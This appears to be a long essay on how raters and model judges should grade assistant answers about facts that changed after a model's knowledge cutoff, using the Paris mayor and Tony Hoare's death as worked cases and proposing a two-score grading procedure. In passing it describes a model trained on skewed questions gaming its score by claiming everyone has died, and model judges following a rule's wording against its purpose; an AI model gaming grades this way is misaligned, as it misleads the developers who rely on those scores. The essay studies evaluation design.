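Leaving out changing facts makes a test easy to maintain, but the results then don't show whether a model gives stale answers. A model could get every SimpleQA question right and still name Hidalgo without a warning in May 2026. The researchers could have kept some changing facts by adding "as of 2023" to the questions, but they ruled that out as contrived. SimpleQA also gives no credit for expressing doubt about a wrong answer, because it marks a reply incorrect if any part contradicts the reference answer, "even if the contradiction is hedged".

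One objection to grading by the cutoff is that it passes answers that mislead people. It would excuse ChatGPT for naming Francis as Pope after his death, and even Copilot, which had found the date he died. In training, it would also remove the incentive to warn that an answer may be out of date or to search for current information.

A more practical difficulty is deciding when the cutoff was. Hoare's death and Hidalgo's departure both fell in March 2026, the stated cutoff of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The answer "Anne Hidalgo" is right if the cutoff means the first of March but wrong if it means the last day. If the model's effective cutoff is earlier in some subjects, the rater has another date to choose from.

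A defender of this standard could reply that only dated claims should get credit. "In January 2026 the mayor of Paris was Anne Hidalgo" is true whenever somebody reads it, and a rater can check it without knowing the model's cutoff. This reply answers most of the objection but gives up much of the original position, because an answer that gives only the mayor's name would no longer pass.

### Judging what the assistant could have known

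Philosophers distinguish what is right given the facts from what is right given the evidence. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), treats these as two useful senses of "right" and "wrong". In an example by Frank Jackson (1991), a doctor can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Given the evidence, the doctor should choose A, even though the doctor can be certain that either B or C is the best choice given the facts.

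Like drug A, the dated answer with a warning can't be the best possible reply to "Who is the mayor of Paris?", because it doesn't name the current mayor. But an assistant without search can only do better by guessing, and most guesses would be wrong. A rater who judges only by the facts would still score a lucky guess above the honest, dated answer.

Similarly, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose in *Truthful AI* (2021) that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. They think it would be unfair to penalise a system for a statement that all the information at the time suggested was true, but they include in that information anything the system could easily have accessed. If a developer or owner should reasonably have supplied a piece of information and didn't, they may be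 responsible instead. A company that gives an assistant neither the date nor a search tool could therefore be to blame for some of its stale answers.

One of their suggested tests uses two accuracy scores between 0 and 1. People or systems with all the current facts give the statement a score g. A group of benchmark AI systems, with limited resources, gives it a score b. The statement is negligent if

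g < T and b < T,

where T is a threshold that can vary with the subject.

Suppose T is 0.5 and the benchmark systems have the assistant's January information and today's date. For "Anne Hidalgo is the mayor of Paris", g is 0. A benchmark system that took account of the coming election and her decision not to stand might put b at 0.03, so the statement is negligent. For "Tony Hoare is alive", g is also 0, but b is about 0.93, so the statement is false but would be negligent only if T were above 0.93. Evans and colleagues allow for high thresholds, noting that a statement more than 50 per cent likely to be true could still be unacceptable if it suggested far more confidence than it deserved.

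Their test still depends partly on whether the answer turns out to be true. If the assistant guesses the new mayor's name correctly, g is 1 and there is no negligent falsehood, even though the assistant had no good reason to state the name as fact. A rater who judged only what the assistant could have known would fail that reply.

The choice of benchmark systems also matters. Evans and colleagues don't want the standard to depend on how capable the system being judged is, because companies could then escape blame by releasing weak ones. They suggest comparing its statement with what other AI systems would say in the same situation. But if every assistant on the market names Hidalgo without a warning, they would all pass. Evans and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that evaluators could build their own comparison systems, though this would be expensive across many subjects.

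### The rater already knows what happened

The most serious objection to this standard is hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was.

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published an experiment in which people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who hadn't learned the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57 per cent. Groups who read that a different outcome had happened also gave that outcome a higher probability. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they hadn't known the outcome, but the bias remained.

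A rater on 31 May is in the same position. Knowing that Hoare has died, the rater may look at his age and decide that any sensible assistant would have given a warning. The real risk over four months was about 7 per cent. If hindsight added as many percentage points as it did in Fischhoff's British-victory group, the rater would put the risk at about 30 per cent, well over the draft rule's threshold of one in ten. The effect would surely differ in size for a question like this, but even a small increase could change the grade. Telling raters to ignore what they know probably wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

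A model rater may also judge an answer by later facts, since the models that Asai and colleagues tested often failed to ignore them when told to.

Raters can, however, use published sources instead of their own sense of what was foreseeable. The date of the Paris election was public before January, and a life table gives the same risk for a 92-year-old whether or not he has since died. Such sources cover many ordinary cases, but they help less with an unexpected resignation or a company's sudden change of policy, where a rater may look back at old news reports and find warning signs that nobody thought important at the time.

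### The mayor and Hoare under each standard

The table shows grades for replies from an assistant that has a January cutoff and is told today's date but can't search. The last column follows the draft rule for warnings.

| Reply on 31 May 2026 | By the facts on the question date | By the facts at the cutoff | By what the assistant could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anne Hidalgo." | Wrong | Right | Fails: an election was due |
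| "In January it was Anne Hidalgo, but Paris was due to vote in March, so there is probably a new mayor." | True, but doesn't name the mayor | Right | Passes |
| The new mayor's real name, as a guess stated as fact | Right | Wrong | Fails: no basis for certainty |
| "Yes, Tony Hoare is alive." | Wrong | Right | Passes: about 93 per cent likely |
| "As far as I know he was alive in January, but he was 92, so please check." | True, but doesn't settle the question | Right | Passes |
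| "No, Tony Hoare has died", as a guess | Right | Wrong | Fails: about 7 per cent likely |

The bare answer about the mayor is false on 31 May, and the assistant had good reason to doubt it, so only grading by the cutoff would mark it correct. The bare answer about Hoare is also false, but it was very probably true given all the information the assistant had, so only grading by the question date would mark it wrong.

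That second verdict would change from late July. At a 20 per cent annual risk of death, the chance that Hoare had died would pass one in ten a little under six months after the cutoff, and the bare "yes" would then need a warning. The verdict would also change if the answer put somebody's health, money or legal position at risk, because the draft rule's threshold then drops from one in ten to one in a hundred.

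When the assistant has a search tool, the two standards mostly agree. It can easily find Hoare's obituary, so by Evans and colleagues' definition it should have known that he had died. The bare "yes" is then both wrong by the facts in May and negligent. Phukan and colleagues can therefore reasonably grade searching assistants by the facts after each change. The two standards would still differ in the hours on 5 March between Hoare's death and the first report of it, or when a careful search found only a reputable but outdated page. Evans and colleagues wouldn't call a statement negligent if the system had good reason to believe its source.

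### Measuring a product and training a model

Part of this dispute comes from using one grade for two purposes. One purpose is to measure what a product gives its users, as the EBU and BBC's study does. For that, the right standard is the facts on the question date, because a reader who believes that Francis is still Pope is wrong whether or not the model could have known better. Google's search ratings are also mainly for measurement. Google uses them to evaluate its search systems, and a rating doesn't directly change where a page ranks.

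What the assistant could have known is usually the better standard for grades used in training, because those grades have to reward something the model can do differently. The model can't learn the new mayor of Paris's name from a low score for "Anne Hidalgo", but it can learn to mention that an election was due after its training data ends.

Grading by today's facts can also work in training if the questions are a fair sample. Suppose raters ask about 100 men aged 92, four months after the cutoff. The answer "he is alive" will be right about 93 times and wrong about seven. These grades give the model the right odds on average, and no rater has to judge what was foreseeable, so hindsight bias doesn't affect them. A few answers get a low score they didn't deserve, but these errors average out over a large sample.

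Real question sets are seldom fair samples, because people tend to ask about things that have changed. In BLINDTOCHANGE, the direct questions about deaths all concern people who have died. This is fine for testing assistants that can search, but a model trained on those questions without search could score perfectly by saying that everybody is dead. A developer who grades by today's facts in training therefore has to include unchanged facts in realistic proportions. Otherwise, raters have to estimate what was foreseeable, which is difficult.

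Grading by the facts at the cutoff is useful for the narrower purpose of finding out what a model has learned. To separate outdated answers from invented ones, Elbadry and colleagues needed to know who held each office when the model's training text ended. A developer can use the same distinction to decide whether a model needs newer text or failed to learn from the text it had. But the developer shouldn't tell the public that an outdated answer is correct because it was true at the cutoff.

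Developers try to improve their scores on public tests, so a test that gives no credit for an outdated answer with a warning discourages them from training assistants to give such warnings. A test could report these answers separately, as neither right nor wrong. Readers would then see how often an assistant misinformed users and how often it left them without a current answer.

The other disagreement is about how much knowledge to expect of an assistant. A large model with a January cutoff can be expected to have learned that Paris votes in March 2026, but a small one may not have. Evans and colleagues would hold both to the same standard, which makes sense for deciding whether a product is good enough to sell. In training, though, penalising the small model for not mentioning an election it never learned about could teach it to make one up. It would be safer to teach it a general warning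 that mayors change, and a rater would have to accept that as enough.

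## How can the grade be written so that raters apply it alike?

A rater needs to record two grades for each reply, because measuring a product and training a model require different standards. Raters can agree on those grades only if they work from the same dates. On 31 May, a rater who followed the French elections will mark "Anne Hidalgo" wrong, but one who missed the news may mark it right. Neither can tell from the reply whether the assistant could have looked the name up.

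The procedure set out here is a proposal. It combines pieces that researchers and developers have published separately, and nobody has tested the combination.

### Existing instructions to raters

OpenAI's instructions to the contractors who rated InstructGPT in 2022 called for truthful replies, meaning accurate ones that don't mislead the user. The published excerpt gives no date for judging accuracy and doesn't mention the model's cutoff. In borderline cases, raters had to ask themselves which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant. If the question is who the mayor of Paris is, that test favours the current name, regardless of how the model arrived at it. OpenAI had raters put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

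*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) adapts some of OpenAI's guidance for people who compare two replies on a scale from 1 to 8. Raters who don't know a topic should do "some light research" or skip the task. This wouldn't help with the mayor, because a rater whose knowledge is out of date won't see the topic as unfamiliar. Lambert doesn't mention dates or cutoffs.

The chip maker NVIDIA has published guidelines for raters with its HelpSteer datasets, which contain human ratings for training reward models. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), raters score correctness from 0 to 4 and tick boxes for faults such as incorrect or missing information. Neither those boxes nor the list of prompts raters should skip covers outdated answers.

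NVIDIA added a rule for outdated answers in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). It set one date, the end of July 2024, for every rater and every model. If a reply would need updating to be right on that date, the rater must tick a box marking it as outdated. The rater must also lower the correctness rating, unless the reply mentions its limitation.

NVIDIA's example is the number of times Spain has won the European football championship. "Three times (1964, 2008, 2012)" was right until Spain won again in July 2024, so that answer gets the tick and a lower rating. The same count introduced with "As of July 2021" gets the tick without the lower rating. A reply also gets only the tick if the assistant declines to name the winner of Euro 2024 and explains that its knowledge ends in May 2023.

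This rule already separates whether an answer is out of date from whether the model handled that well. Raters who work months apart also look for the same answer because they use a common date. But NVIDIA doesn't specify how far to lower the rating, although it suggests deducting two or four points for replies in the wrong language. It also makes no allowance for changes that nobody could have foreseen. If the date were moved to May 2026, the bare answers about Hidalgo and Tony Hoare would both lose marks.

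NVIDIA's raters discard prompts that need information from after July 2024 or knowledge of today's date, and any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The ratings will therefore give a reward model few examples in which an outdated answer could do serious harm. Raters may also disagree about what to discard. In February 2025, one rater could have skipped "Who is the US president?" while another graded it as of July 2024, when the answer was Joe Biden.

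### The rater's information sheet

Under the proposal, one person prepares a sheet for each question and a second person checks it. Everyone who grades a reply to that question then uses the same sheet. For the mayor of Paris it would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date shown to the assistant | 31 May 2026 |
| Knowledge cutoff | January 2026 according to the developer; no earlier cutoff known for this subject |
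| Search | Not available (or: available, full log attached) |
| Reference answers | Anne Hidalgo, 2014 to 28 March 2026; her successor, by name, from then on |
| Changes due after the cutoff | City election in March 2026; Hidalgo announced in November 2024 that she would not stand |
| Warning required | Yes, because a change was due |
| Last checked | 31 May 2026 |

The first entry is not trivial, because the model may receive a date besides the one the developer types into the prompt. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. Three of them gave that date. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, because OpenAI's platform had inserted a system message with the real date and the model gave it priority. A rater who assumed the earlier date would have judged that model's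 replies against the wrong date.

Platforms can also add cutoffs to the prompt. In another forum thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a poster who seems to be on OpenAI's staff confirms that the company added a sentence about the cutoff to GPT-4o mini's system message. The poster says that without it, the model couldn't identify the limit of its knowledge and made more mistakes about the previous year. The preparer should copy both dates from the complete prompt, including anything the platform added.

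The search log should contain every query, the results with their dates, and the pages the assistant opened. Raters need this log because an assistant can cite an official site it never opened, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in its answer about PayPal.

Each reference answer has a start date and an end date, which are easy to record when the source is a dated list such as Wikidata. The dates let raters reuse the sheet. The right answer is "Anne Hidalgo" if the prompt gives the date as 31 January, and her successor's name if it gives 31 May.

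To limit hindsight bias, whoever fills in the changes that were due should use only sources from before the cutoff, and ideally shouldn't know what happened next. For an unscheduled change, they enter a probability from a published table. The entry for Hoare would be "aged 92, about a 7 per cent chance of death in four months; no warning required". Raters then don't have to decide what was foreseeable, the question they would be most likely to disagree on.

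### The grading steps

1. Mark every claim in the reply that depends on the state of the world today. Include claims that the reply relies on without stating them, such as that a person it recommends is alive.
2. Find the value of each claim on the sheet, once for the cutoff and once for the question date.
3. If the value has not changed since six months before the cutoff, grade the claim as usual. If the sheet requires a warning or the rules require a search, check for that as well, because an election calls for a warning even when the incumbent wins.
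4. If the value changed later than that, don't mark the old value down merely for being old. Check whether the reply dates it and warns of the change. If search was available, check the log for a query about the fact and a page recent enough to settle it.
5. Record two scores, one for current accuracy and one for conduct.

Raters grade current accuracy as *current* if the reply gives the right value for the question date, *false* if it presents any other value as current, and *no current answer* otherwise.

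Conduct also has three grades. A reply *fails* if it presents something as current without a good basis. That covers invented facts, errors that the training text should have prevented, and old values given with neither the warning nor the search that the rules require. A reply is *partial* if it isn't misleading but lacks a required element, such as the date, or adds a warning that the sheet doesn't call for. Anything else is a *pass*. A reply with several claims gets the lowest grade earned by any claim that matters to the answer.

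Product measurement uses current accuracy, and a developer or an outside tester would publish all three shares. The reward depends on conduct, which includes getting a fact right if it hasn't changed, so it still favours accurate answers. The developer has to turn the three grades into numbers, and should check that those numbers make a warning the best choice wherever the rule requires one.

### Grading the five replies about the mayor

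| Reply on 31 May 2026 | Current accuracy | Conduct without search | Conduct with search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anne Hidalgo." | False | Fail: an election was due, and there is no warning | Fail: the assistant didn't search, or relied on an old page |
| Hidalgo's name with a January date and a warning about the election | No current answer | Pass: the user gets everything the assistant could know | Partial if it didn't search; pass if a proper search found nothing newer and the reply admits this |
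| "I don't know." | No current answer | Partial: it misleads nobody, but omits the January name and the election | Partial: it omits the same information, whether or not the assistant searched |
| An invented successor | False | Fail: the assistant had no basis for the name | Fail: no page in the log supports the name |
| The new mayor's name | Current | No grade: the rater can't tell a guess from knowledge | Pass if the log has a page from after the election and the reply gives its date; otherwise partial |

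An answer that gives only the name fails in both columns, but a developer can tell from the log what to fix. An assistant that never searched needs to learn when to search, while one that searched and used a page from 2025 needs to learn to check the date.

The dated answer with a warning scores better than "I don't know" when the assistant can't search. This fixes the weakness in OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, where a rater could count the more useful reply as a hedged wrong answer. When the assistant can search, the same answer gets only a partial grade, because a user shouldn't have to look up what the assistant could have found in seconds. If the assistant searched for the office and found nothing later than February, it has done all it could.

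An assistant that always says "I don't know" gets at most a partial grade on this question, so training still gives it an incentive to improve. But it gets a higher grade than an assistant that makes up a successor.

The hardest case to grade is a reply that gives the new mayor's name without a search. A confident guess deserves to fail even when it is right, but the assistant may instead have seen text from after its stated cutoff or worked the answer out. Walters and colleagues left out changes announced before 1 February 2026, but Luna still answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without searching. A rater can't tell from one reply which of these happened, so it is safest to record the answer as current and leave it out of the reward. A correct guess then earns nothing, and a wrong one still fails. The developer can also ask the model about other events of March 2026 to check whether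 its training text extends to that month.

### A false answer that deserves a pass

Suppose the user asks whether Tony Hoare is alive, and an assistant without search replies, "Yes, Tony Hoare is alive." The claim was true at the cutoff but is false on 31 May, so the rater marks current accuracy as false. Because the change came after the cutoff, the rater goes to the fourth step, finds that the sheet required no warning, and marks conduct as a pass.

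The assistant passes despite making a false statement about a dead man, because it had good reason to think the statement was true. The error still counts in the product measurement, so the developer can't use the pass to make its assistant look more accurate than it was.

The grade depends on the request. If the assistant suggests Hoare for the foreword in a list of five men of his age, the draft rule requires a warning above the list, and a list without one fails. Raters using their own sense of fairness would probably grade the two replies the same.

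With search available, the bare "yes" ought to fail, but the draft search rule doesn't quite cover this case. It requires a check on people over 80 whom the assistant suggests for future work, and this user only asked whether a person was alive. A human rater might overlook the gap and apply the rule's obvious purpose, but a model rater might not.

### Raters who follow the wording

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models follow their developers' published rules, using AI models, sometimes the same ones, as judges. It covered 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution and the 23 rules for Sparrow, with 20 test prompts for each, written with the help of GPT-4.1. In the main comparison, each developer's own model answered the prompts and judged whether its answers complied. The average share of compliant answers was 82 per cent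 for Anthropic, 76 for OpenAI and 64 for Google.

A low share could mean that the model broke the rule or that the judge misread it. The results changed little when the researchers averaged the verdicts of three judges from different developers, so the judges seem to have been about equally strict overall. They could still have disagreed about particular answers.

Judges can agree and still be wrong. In one statement, OpenAI told the assistant to help prevent imminent harm, but also to avoid advice that could injure someone if improper, and to offer a disclaimer and generic safety tips instead. The judges marked models that explained how to perform CPR as non-compliant, although CPR could save the person's life. The researchers concluded that the judges had followed the statement's narrow wording and missed its purpose. A more concrete statement, that refusals should usually be one sentence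 with a brief apology, was easy to evaluate.

The models in that study are now old, but the remedy takes little work. Before training on a rule, a developer can look for replies that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose, or that serve its purpose but break its wording. Hoare's case is one example, and the rule needs a small amendment to cover it, requiring the assistant to check whether a person over 80 is alive if the user asks or if the answer suggests that person for future work.

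### When the cutoff is blurred

The third and fourth steps depend on whether a fact changed before or after the cutoff, but a model's effective cutoff may be earlier than the stated one. The six-month margin is meant to cover most of that difference. Six months is an example value, based on the largest gap between the two dates that Anthropic gave for any model in May 2026. A developer with better measurements should use those.

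Gemini 3.8 Flash has a stated cutoff of March 2026, and the margin means that raters don't have to decide whether this is the first or the last day of the month. Hidalgo's departure falls inside the margin either way, so the rater checks the reply for a date and a warning. The margin also excuses some models for giving old values that they could have updated. This should be uncommon, because for an office held for 72 months on average, about 8 per cent of holders change in any six months.

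A six-month margin is too short for subjects in which Gemini's knowledge may stop at January 2025. If an official was replaced in June 2025, the rater would treat the old name as an ordinary error, and training would penalize the model for not knowing about a change that was absent from its training data. To avoid this, the developer has to test the model with dated questions on each subject and record the result on the sheet.

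### Mistakes on the sheet

People misremember when things happened, so a rater shouldn't supply the dates from memory. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a test of language models in Urdu, encouraged its annotators to look up dates, capitals and historical events on Google or Wikipedia. They had 15 to 30 seconds per question, including the search. That may be enough to confirm a capital, but not to find two officeholders, the date of the change and what people knew about it beforehand. A longer search is practical if one sheet can be used to grade many replies.

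The same project gave each question to two annotators and dropped the question if they chose different answers. This filter would work poorly for time-sensitive facts, since annotators are most likely to disagree about facts that have just changed. A third person should settle those cases.

A sheet can also miss a change. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, measured how such gaps affect model raters. They took 48 pairs of internet standards documents, the newer of which had replaced the older, and had judges assess answers that cited one of the pair as the current standard. The judges received the title, date and abstract of both documents, and in some tests also a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the entries in that record. The table covers the 24 answers that cited a replaced document whose entry was missing.

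| Judge | Errors caught without the record | Errors caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges had the same evidence in both tests, but they often accepted the record and reported no problem. Changing the record's wording from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't help. When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the problems it had been missing. The warning also brought back false alarms about older documents still in force.

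A preparer who missed the Paris election would write "Anne Hidalgo, 2014 to the present", and a model rater might then ignore a newer page in the search log. The sheet should therefore include the date it was last checked and a reminder that it may lack recent changes. Raters also need a way to report a conflict. When Shah and colleagues let judges give "the record conflicts with the evidence" as a reason, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 answers, but the other models rarely or never did, so people would have to review some of the replies that model raters pass.

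### Reference answers that expire

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, show what happens when nobody updates the answers. They took the time-sensitive questions from five popular tests published between 2017 and 2023, and compared the reference answers with what an automated search found in July 2025. Their drift score is

drift = questions whose reference answer differs from the current one ÷ all time-sensitive questions.

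The share of reference answers that were outdated ranged from 24 per cent for Natural Questions to 64 per cent for BoolQ. Models sometimes gave the current answer and lost the mark because the reference was old. GPT-4o mini lost marks this way on 17 to 24 per cent of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the test, while Llama 2, an older model, did so on 9 to 15 per cent. One outdated reference named China as the country with the most people, but India now has more.

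The true drift is probably smaller. When people checked a sample, the automated search had reported its evidence correctly about 90 per cent of the time, and the checkers agreed only moderately with one another. BoolQ's questions are yes-or-no, so its score of 64 per cent would mean that nearly two-thirds of the answers had flipped in six years, which is hard to believe. But even a few expired references would do harm in training, because the model would be rewarded for repeating old facts.

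Answers can go out of date within months. If a developer trains on labels that are three months old, the ageing formula gives a 4 per cent chance that an office has changed hands since, and a 39 per cent chance that a price with a typical life of six months has changed. For an assistant without search, the developer can avoid this problem by fixing the date in the prompt. If the prompt gives the date as 31 May, the answer for 31 May is still right in August.

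This doesn't work with live search, because the search will return August's prices even if the assistant is working as though it were May. The developer can give it saved results from May, much as Walters and colleagues gave every model the same ten results. Otherwise, someone has to check the sheet again just before training.

### Model raters with old knowledge

A model used as a rater has its own knowledge cutoff, and giving it the right answer may not be enough. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that model judges tended to trust their own knowledge over a reference answer that contradicted it. The problem almost disappeared when the reference agreed with what they knew, so they were able to follow the grading instructions. *Task Matters* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT-4o in a check of 50 examples, and warns that the bias may be stronger in more advanced models. A rater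 with a January cutoff might therefore pass "Anne Hidalgo" even when the sheet names her successor. Walters and colleagues used a safeguard that would help. When their automatic checks couldn't decide whether a cited page supported an answer, a model could pass the answer only by quoting a supporting passage word for word. People made or confirmed every negative judgement. Under this rule, a model couldn't pass "Anne Hidalgo" as current without quoting a line on the sheet that covered 31 May, and couldn't reject her successor's name by itself.

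### Checking that raters agree

High overall agreement can hide disagreement about stale answers, because most facts in a realistic sample haven't changed. Suppose two raters grade 100 replies, each fails ten, and they agree on 90. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa is then

(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

These two raters agreed on failing only five replies, and each failed another five that the other passed. A developer should therefore measure agreement separately for facts that changed after the cutoff.

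The documents test could also be used to train and screen raters. Shah and colleagues repeated each faulty answer with an earlier question date, when the cited document was still in force. In a pilot, this exposed a model that flagged nearly every old citation, whatever the question date. They also counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the right reason for it.

For the question about the mayor of Paris, a practice set could include the reply "Anne Hidalgo" on 31 January, which should pass, and the same reply on 31 May, which should fail. It should also include a city that re-elected its mayor in March, where an answer from memory is still correct but needed a warning that it might be out of date. Raters would have to name the fault as well as choose a grade. Someone who fails the May reply because "Hidalgo was never mayor" has the right grade for the wrong reason, and is likely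 to grade the next outdated answer as an invention.

Requiring a fixed answer line, such as "cannot verify", would make replies easier to grade consistently, but it can also change how the assistant behaves. When Walters and colleagues required one, Luna's rate of endorsing false claims fell by 17.5 percentage points. Such a test would make the assistant look more careful than it is in ordinary conversation, so raters should also practise on replies in free prose.
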